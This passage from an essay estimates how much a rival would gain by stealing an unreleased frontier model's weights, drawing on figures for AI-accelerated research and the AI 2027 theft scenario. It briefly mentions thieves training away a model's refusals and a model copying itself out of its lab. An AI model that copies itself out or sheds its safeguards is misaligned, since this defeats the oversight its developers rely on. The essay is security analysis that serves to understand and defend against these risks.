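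The partners' work would still be useful after a theft. Once they fix a flaw, the thief can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix. But the partners would lose the chance to fix flaws before anyone attacked, and they would have no reason to hurry, because nobody would have told them that an attacker already had the model.

### Abilities with no public equal

Defenders can download an open-weight model and test it, which gives them some idea of what attackers can do. With an unreleased model, they must rely on what its developer tells them. Public models may not match the unreleased model's best abilities, and some internal copies lack safeguards.

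In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

The results from the end of the year are more serious. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They have not published their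 methods or said exactly when they found the weaknesses.

They also wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Two days before the statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That may still be right, since a mathematical weakness cannot always be used in an attack. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

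This is strong evidence that models inside laboratories can help people do dangerous things that no outsider is known to have matched. It is weaker evidence about what a thief could do with the weights, because nobody outside knows how much the researchers contributed or how much computing the work took. For some purposes, a written account of the weaknesses would be more useful to steal than the model, because it would be far smaller and the thief could read it without AI chips.

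Both companies are now also adding safeguards to their internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should reduce misuse by staff or by someone who gets into an account, but they would do less against someone who stole the weights and could train the refusals away.

The statement also suggests that protection can keep such discoveries scarce for only a limited time. Two companies made them separately, though the statement doesn't say whether they found the same weaknesses. It also warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Another developer may well make similar discoveries once its models are good enough, without stealing anything.

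### Does a delay of a few months matter?

The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders can work. Suppose a thief takes a model on day s, defenders finish their work on day f, and an equal model becomes freely available on day w. If they finish after the theft, the theft adds

min(f, w) − s

days on which the thief can do harm that protection would have prevented. Take the Mythos Preview figures, with s = 0 and w = 253. If defenders find a software flaw and everyone installs the fix by day 100, a theft adds 100 days of danger. Without a theft there would have been none, since the fix was in place before the free model arrived. Now suppose that the defence is a programme of new vaccines and disease monitoring that starts on day 42 and takes three years. It finishes on day 1,137. The free model leaves people exposed for 884 days whether or not anyone steals anything, and a theft adds 253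 more.

A few months of secrecy can prevent a harm altogether if defenders can patch against it quickly. When defences take longer, secrecy only postpones the danger, but the delay can still be very valuable if each day of danger carries a small chance of catastrophe.

Cryptography falls between these cases. A remedy exists, but organisations have to replace old systems throughout their networks. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over this and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Even at that pace, the work may take about as long as open models take to catch up with a closed one. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, because the move to new algorithms had already begun (quoted in Willison, 2026). The later December findings strengthen his point, since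 the replacement standards have so far held up.

New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. If someone turned the new weaknesses into a practical attack, old diplomatic cables could become readable years after their senders had upgraded their encryption. A few months' delay helps only to the extent that people send fewer vulnerable messages in the meantime.

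Biological weapons are the clearest example of a threat that takes a long time to defend against. Toner's examples of defences, which she calls a sketch and not expert recommendations, include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and expanding disease monitoring. Governments could probably buy masks or tighten screening within months, but new medicines usually take years. The time to prepare for one risk has probably run out already. Toner cites OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The warning concerned Deep Research, which ran on a version of o3, and open-weight models have since matched o3 in general ability. Protecting today's best models can still delay help with harder work, but it can't withdraw any help that open models already provide.

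Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats a few months either way as less of a concern, arguing that societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first small one. If criminals used AI to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. The essay argues that much the same would happen with bioterrorism, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and a small attack would bring a crackdown. It also gives the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI offers mild help and the time it offers extreme help.

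Theft makes that counterargument stronger. The essay's reasoning is about open models, which improve step by step in public, so weaker versions can cause the first alarms. Someone who stole an unreleased model could skip several of those steps and go straight to the strong version. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the unreleased model is in biology, which outsiders don't know.

### A secret copy and a public leak

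The harm from a theft would depend on what the thief did with the model. A state that stole it for spying would have good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing it would alert the laboratory, give the model to the state's enemies and speed up the repair of the flaws the state wanted to exploit. The state would probably use the model on chosen targets, perhaps including its archive of recorded messages. Criminals would not have the model yet, so everyone else would still have the usual buffer against them.

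A leak would end the buffer for everyone at once, like an unplanned open-weight release. Few people have the chips to run a very large model, but a few criminal groups with rented servers could do a lot of damage. In biology, the most worrying users would be small groups without expertise, since a state with a weapons programme already has trained staff. If the leak were public, defenders would at least know about it. They could give security teams wider access the same day and tell hospitals and power companies to install fixes immediately.

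States are the most capable thieves and would probably be the most discreet users of a stolen model, but their secret copy could also leak. Once a state has a copy, criminals' chances of getting it depend partly on that state's security, which the laboratory doesn't control. Laboratories therefore can't judge the misuse risk only by who is most likely to break in.

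## How much do internal models speed up AI research?

A stolen model loses most of its value as a product once open models match it, but a rival keeps any research it did with the model before then. The rival's head start therefore depends mainly on the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes with the model than without AI help. At a speed-up of 2, the rival does two months' worth of research in each month it uses the model.

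Figures for Anthropic in 2026 run from 1.1 to 12. Much of that spread arises because people measure different things.

### Code, labour and progress

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- Code output is how much code each person produces.
- Research labour is how much work researchers get done in a day, including planning, reading and analysis as well as coding.
- Overall progress is how fast the laboratory's models improve. A head start depends on this one.

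Code output can grow much faster than research labour because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Progress can in turn be much slower to grow than labour, since researchers also need chips to run their experiments. Suppose a researcher takes 20 days to try one idea, and AI makes only the coding eight times faster.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 | 1 |
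| Planning and analysis | 4 | 4 |
| Running the experiment on scarce chips | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

The researcher's own work falls from 12 days to 5, so labour is 2.4 times as productive. But the experiment still takes eight days, so each idea takes 13 days instead of 20, and the researcher gets through ideas only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the wait for the experiment would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

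Real laboratories have more room than this. A researcher with time to spare can design better experiments, or try an idea on a small model first, and so learn more from the same chips. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt allows for this with a formula for how much faster a laboratory finds better methods:

S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the increase in research labour and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. If labour doubles and computing power stays the same, S is about 1.46.

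Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, applied this kind of reasoning to a figure from Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors were each adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 (Kwa 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model gives labour of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its old level. Greenblatt's formula then gives an S of about 1.8.

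The estimate of 2.8 hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes badly, researchers spend less of their time coding, so producing eight times as much code means each hour of coding has become more than eight times as productive. That frees a lot of time for other work, and labour still increases about 2.8 times. A more serious problem is that AI may write longer code for the same job. Kwa calculates that if it writes 1.8 times as many lines, a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, labour has only about doubled. His central estimate is 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. He leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and including it would raise the estimate.

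Getting from S to overall progress takes one more step, because models also improve when laboratories train them with more computing power, which AI help with research doesn't directly change. If better methods and more training compute each supplied half of past progress, finding methods 1.8 times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. So an eightfold increase in code might mean that models improve 40 per cent faster.

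### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since measured overall progress at Anthropic more directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

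METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

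Adding the scores of newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone. The internal models' scores make that explanation hard to maintain.

A faster pace may have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

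Outsiders can't check that 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would probably not settle the matter either. (The redactions also show that Anthropic thinks facts about its research would help competitors, even without the weights.)

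Two critics offer other explanations for at least part of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a post on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report came out, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR agrees that causes other than AI help probably mattered in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace high since, but its reasons are redacted. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4, which fits nostalgebraist's account fairly well. But METR suggests the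 figure may instead be lower because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but argues that this gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power would make methods advance twice as fast, while doubling labour alone would make them advance only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His estimate assumes that Anthropic bought the extra chips, which he infers from its incentives. If he is right, AI alone speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 1.5.

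### How much more productive would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Because some progress comes from training compute, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra tentatively estimates that AI has now increased research labour tenfold.

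That is far above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. Either AI help grew enormously in a few months, METR's doubling partly reflects other causes, or one of the simple formulas is wrong. All three seem likely to contribute to the gap.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold increase in productivity from internal models, up from a median of fourfold in a company survey in March. These reports are weak evidence of how much the models actually help. In a trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own productivity. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. The rise from four to twelve is somewhat better evidence than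 either number, at least if staff have misjudged their productivity in the same way each time.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's public statements have moved in the same direction. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. In its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

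Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

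In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so this is a weaker claim than saying AI is about to double progress. Based on the policy and METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

### What models can do in research tests

Laboratory-wide figures mix the contributions of people, chips and models. Tests of single models avoid this, though most cover only models that outsiders can use.

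In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much a researcher learns from each hour of computing. They wrote eight new problems typical of AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate research judgement from coding skill, they had the model under test only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and last up to 120 hours in total.

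Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, under the same limits and with the same coding model, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading. The experts could not use AI to design experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

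Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for a human. This would ease the bottleneck in Greenblatt's formula, because choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times the chips. If a laboratory got the full benefit in its own work, this alone would make methods advance about 1.45 times as fast.

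AI research probably wouldn't get the full benefit. The test problems were small and came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from random variation.

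None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component absent from the published literature, and the human solutions didn't either. This suggests the problems mostly rewarded skilful combination of known methods, so the results don't show how models would do where progress needs new ideas.

Choosing which problem to work on is another skill that TasteVal doesn't cover. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers.

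Models have also done badly when they had to complete a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave models two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The models did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and a laboratory with better tools than the study's general-purpose agent software might have done better.

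The two rejections suggest that the public models of mid-2026 could not replace a research team, but they are much weaker evidence about how much a model can speed up a team's work. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions and throw away bad results while models do most of the coding and run many of the experiments. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before automating it.

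### The present range and how fast it is changing

The evidence is consistent with AI speeding up Anthropic's overall research progress by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.6 in the autumn of 2026. The low end is based on METR's lower figure of 1.3, with about half of the increase attributed to AI. The high end is based on METR's upper figure of 3, with 80 per cent of the increase attributed to AI. A value between 1.4 and 1.8 seems most likely, since Kwa's calculation from code output gives about 1.4 for the spring and METR's central figures give about 1.8 for the autumn. A rival that already uses good public or open models for its research would gain less than the full speed-up from a stolen internal model.

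No comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to be public. Their internal models may be just as useful, but the range comes from one company.

The speedup is also changing quickly. Kwa reports Anthropic's code output per person for three quarters, and each figure gives a rough estimate of overall progress under the same assumptions as before.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Research labour | Pace of finding better methods | Overall progress |
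|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |

Code output more than tripled over this period, while the estimated pace of overall progress rose by about a fifth. Much more capable models may therefore add only modestly to the speed-up, as long as chips for experiments stay scarce.

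TasteVal shows a similar split. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency with experiments, meaning how soon they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before. But the quality of their final solutions has doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration.

The main disagreement about the next year is whether a shortage of computing power will stop the speed-up from growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour already rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but that experiments could still become the limit a little later. His argument is weaker if much of the doubling came from reinforcement learning or extra chips. However, forecasts have so far tended to be too low.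 Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

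## How much would a rival gain from a stolen internal model?

Under moderate assumptions, a rival with plenty of chips that stole a leading laboratory's internal model in late 2026 would speed up its research by one to four months. A rival short of chips would gain less. The gain would be larger if internal models eventually made research several times faster, and much of the case for heavy security depends on that possibility.

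### The head-start argument

A country that copies or steals American models only after their release will always be some months behind. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that it can catch up only by stealing internal models as soon as they exist. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to keep that model private for months. Stealing GPT-5 on launch day would not have given a thief the model that was better at mathematics.

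Theft would also save the cost of training, which was then approaching $1 billion for a leading model. Delaney and Acharya expect stolen models to become more valuable as AI takes over more of AI research, because a model that does research can help build its successor. They think that if China stole a system that could automate research, the country's energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could shift the balance of technological power in its favour.

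The Cipher Brief makes the related claim that stolen internal models could give China long-term technological parity with the United States. Parity would last only if China used the models to do research it could not otherwise have done in time, because stolen models don't improve by themselves and the laboratories they came from will soon have better ones.

Even then, a stolen model mainly stops the leader from pulling further ahead. Two laboratories with the same model, the same chips and equally good staff would do research at the same pace. To overtake, the thief would also need more chips or better ideas, or would have to skip work that slows the leader down, such as safety testing.

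### What a thief would want the weights for

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that several possible motives for theft are weak. Selling access to a stolen model is unpromising because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If the model were unreleased, the thief would briefly have a unique product, but the laboratory could then release the model itself and would probably win the customers.

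The thief could instead sell the file to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee doubts it would sell for that much, because a released model is worth little more than the open-weight models that are only a couple of months behind it. It would also have few buyers, because only countries trying to build the most advanced AI would have much use for it.

Activists might publish a stolen model because they believe in open software. A government would want to keep its copy secret, partly because the laboratory could prove where a published model came from, for example by having trained it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Banerjee also lists misuse without safeguards and the possibility of a model copying itself out.

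Speeding up AI research is the strongest reason to steal an unreleased model when open models are only months behind. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally to make AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole the model could use it in the same way, and open models would be no substitute until one of them was equally good at research. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that didn't speed up research might be much less worth stealing.

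Secrecy alone doesn't make a model valuable to a rival laboratory that wants to build better models of its own. If an unreleased model were useless for AI research, such a laboratory would seem to gain little from stealing it, though a spy agency might still want it for codebreaking or hacking.

### A simple estimate

The formula below is an illustration and leaves out a good deal. Let v₁ be the rival's research speed with the stolen model, v₀ its speed with the best model it could get without stealing, and E the exclusive period in months. Both speeds are multiples of the rival's pace without any AI help. Then

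gain in research-months = (v₁ − v₀) × E

where a research-month is what the rival would achieve in one month without AI.

A reasonable value for v₁ is 1.7, near the upper end of the most likely range for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. A reasonable value for v₀ is 1.2, the midpoint of two rough estimates based on Anthropic's code output. These put its speed-up at 1.1 in late 2025 and 1.3 in early 2026, when its staff were using models that open-weight developers have since roughly matched. The difference between v₁ and v₀ is 0.5, so the rival gains half a research-month for every month it has the model to itself.

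The extra research also has a value in calendar time. Once the exclusive period is over, the rival would have had an equal model anyway, so it works at speed v₁ whether or not it stole anything. The theft has therefore brought its research forward by

H = (v₁ − v₀) × E ÷ v₁ = E × (1 − v₀ ÷ v₁)

| Exclusive period | When it might apply | Research-months gained | Months brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
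| 4 months | Theft on the day of public release | 2 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | Theft on the first day of three months' internal use | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | Theft of a model that the laboratory keeps private for longer | 6 | 3.5 |

The speeds matter at least as much as the period, and they are harder to measure. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. The next table keeps the period at seven months and varies the speeds. Its second and fourth rows use the ends of the range for Anthropic, and the last uses Banerjee's hypothetical GPT-8.

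| Speed with the stolen model | Speed without it | Research-months gained | Months brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 2.6 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 26.6 | 5.3 |

However fast the stolen model makes research, H is always smaller than E, so a theft can't bring a rival forward by more than the time it would have waited for an equal model. The warning in *AI Security Priorities* that a theft could erase potentially years of advantage can therefore be true in calendar time only if the rival is years behind. Open models are currently only months behind.

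The warning could still come true if the gain is measured in research. With the hypothetical GPT-8, the rival gets only five months ahead of where it would otherwise be, but because research goes five times as fast, those months equal more than two years of work at its old pace. Whether the five months matter then depends on what can happen in them at that speed.

The formula also suggests that the rival with most to gain would be a developer with many chips, good researchers and weak models. Few developers fit that description, since those with the chips and the researchers usually have fairly good models too. Another leading American laboratory would gain little because its own internal models are nearly as good, so v₀ is close to v₁ and E is short. A country with no serious AI programme would also gain little, since it has no research to speed up.

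### Fewer chips

China, the rival that American writers usually have in mind, is short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If China's share had stayed the same, Chinese companies would have owned the equivalent of about a million.

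A thief may be able to use more computing power than it owns, because AI developers rent most of theirs and a Chinese company might rent some abroad. The leading American laboratories also don't have the other 95 per cent to themselves. If the Chinese government pooled every chip in the country for one developer, that developer would have a fifth of the computing power of an American laboratory that used a quarter of the world's total.

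Having fewer chips reduces the rival's gain partly because the rival can run fewer experiments in each research-month, which makes each month worth less. By Greenblatt's formula, a rival with as many researchers as the leader but a fifth of the chips works at about 48% of the leader's pace (0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48). Its 3.5 research-months are then worth about 1.7 of the leader's.

The rival also has to run the stolen model. Anthropic's staff can use a very large number of copies, and a rival that can run fewer would get a smaller speed-up from the same weights. If it got only half of the added speed, v₁ would be 1.45, and the gain over seven months would fall from 3.5 to 1.75 research-months, or about 0.85 of the leader's. Distillation would ease this problem but make the model somewhat less capable.

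The shortage could ease if the United States relaxed its export rules or smuggling increased, but Chinese production seems unlikely to end it soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028. China needs chips to turn electricity into AI research, even if Delaney and Acharya are right that it can build power stations faster than the United States.

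### Know-how outside the file

A laboratory's speed-up comes not only from its model but also from software that lets many copies work together, data and test problems for training the next model, and its staff's months of practice in deciding what to delegate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but most of a laboratory's know-how is in its code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little besides the architecture.

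One exception is a model trained on the laboratory's own internal documents, because a thief might be able to get research secrets by asking it for them. A reader of Banerjee's essay replied that current models probably haven't seen much of this material and might not repeat it reliably. But a laboratory that wants its internal model to help its staff has an obvious reason to train it on such documents, so this could become a bigger problem.

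The missing know-how probably delays the rival's use of the model. Suppose the rival spends six weeks getting the model to run efficiently and building tools around it. At a speed difference of 0.5, a theft with a four-month exclusive period then yields 1.25 research-months instead of 2, a loss of more than a third. With a twelve-month period, it yields 5.25 instead of 6, a loss of only an eighth.

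This correction would hardly apply to some thieves. Banerjee remarks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets already. But a rival that had been reading a laboratory's code and messages would be doing better research even before it got the weights. Its v₀ would be higher, so the weights would add less.

### One theft or several

A single stolen model soon goes out of date because the leading laboratories release new ones so often. A thief that could steal each new internal model would keep its advantage as long as it had access. If it gained half a research-month each month, it would gain 12 research-months in two years.

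Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only one chance, because the laboratory would tighten its security after a theft, but would not be surprised if they had many, given how hard security is. The number of chances depends largely on whether the laboratory notices the theft. A state that copied the weights undetected and kept its access could steal the next model too, so detecting a theft can be nearly as valuable as preventing one.

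A thief who expects to get only one attempt also has to choose when to make it. If the theft happened today, it might gain the thief 3.5 research-months. In a year, the best internal model might make research three times as fast, while the thief's own models make it 1.8 times as fast. A theft then, with the same seven-month period, would gain (3 − 1.8) × 7, or 8.4 research-months. If the thief has a 50 per cent chance of success now, waiting is better if the chance next year is above about 21 per cent. A laboratory that sees no attempts to steal its weights this year therefore can't conclude that nobody is preparing one.

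A rival can gain from some internal models without having their weights. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025, an employee of the American government's cost-cutting office accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone who used such access for research would gain from it until the company noticed and closed it, so their exclusive period could last only days.

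### When the model helps to build its successor

The formula treats research speed as fixed, but better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects a lead in research speed to compound for this reason and thinks this will push laboratories to improve their security.

How a rival's head start from theft changes over time depends on where it gets its next models. In the seven-month case, for example, the theft gives the rival 3.5 research-months and brings it forward by 2.1 months. Suppose AI later makes research five times as fast as it would be without AI.

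- If the rival builds its own successors, and they are better than anything it could download, it reaches each later stage 2.1 months sooner than it would have done. At five times the old pace, 2.1 months is worth about 10 research-months, so the head start has tripled in research terms.
- If the rival relies on open-weight models, its speed rises on the same dates with or without the theft. It keeps the original 3.5 research-months, but at the new pace it would need only three weeks to do that much work.

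Compounding therefore helps a thief that can already train models near the frontier much more than one that only uses them. It also helps the victim, because a leader with five times as many chips will usually improve its models faster than the thief. The gap can then reopen, even though both started from the same model.

### A race in two steps

The head-start argument is most serious when AI does nearly all of the research. In an example posted in an online discussion of AI security, the leader has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. That model needs four months to train a much better one. The better model needs another four months to train a superintelligent one (far more capable than people), so the leader reaches superintelligence in eight months.

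A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. It needs 40 months if it has the leader's first model. Building an equivalent model itself would add 18 months, for a total of 58.

| | Leader | Rival after a theft | Rival without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 8 months | 40 months | 58 months |
| The fastest rival that the leader considers plausible | 8 months | 10 months | 22 months |

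On the central estimates, the leader wins easily even if a rival steals its model. The theft cuts its margin from 50 months to 32, which is still much longer than the race itself.

The argument depends on the second row. The leader doesn't know its rival's pace, and its 80 per cent range for each of the rival's steps is 5 to 80 months. The example uses 12 months as the low estimate for building the first model without a theft. It then compares 5 months after a theft with 17 months without one, but those figures include only one of the two steps. With both steps, the rival might arrive in 10 months after a theft and 22 months without one.

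A leader working at full speed would still be first, by two months in one case and 14 in the other. If it used half its computing power for safety research and its progress slowed in proportion, it would need 16 months, which would beat a rival that needs 22 months but not one that needs 10. On these numbers, security gives the leader time to be careful, if it chooses to use the time that way.

The second row is an extreme case. It requires the rival to be fast at both steps, which is less likely than being fast at one. It also requires the leader to be no faster than expected while its rival is four times as fast. If the steps turned out to be easy for everyone, the leader would speed up too and keep its advantage. So the leader must fear something particular to the rival, such as hidden chips or a better method. Better intelligence about the rival could reduce that fear even if the weights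 were no safer.

The central estimates may overstate how long the rival would need, though, because they assume that a fifth of the chips means a fifth of the pace. If the two sides have equal research labour, Greenblatt's formula gives the rival 0.48 of the leader's pace. Each step would then take it a little over eight months, and it would need about 16.5 months after a theft and 34.5 without one. Equal labour is unlikely when AI does 90 per cent of the work, since the rival can run fewer copies of the model, so it would probably need between 16.5 and 40 months after a theft. The leader still wins throughout that range, but at the lower end a few setbacks could make it lose.

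### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario describes one possible future, and its authors have since stressed that they don't know when the most advanced systems will arrive.

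In the AI 2027 scenario, an internal model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on methods 50 per cent faster in early 2026. AI 2027 estimates that stealing it would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. That would be true only if China's own models gave its researchers almost no help. If those models already made the researchers 1.2 times as fast, going to 1.5 times with Agent-1 would be an improvement of 25 per cent.

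China's leaders expect to get only one good chance to steal a model, so they pass up Agent-1 and wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. Someone with an insider's credentials gets into about 25 servers and copies about 4 per cent of the model file from each. The transfer takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects it, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help guard the company.

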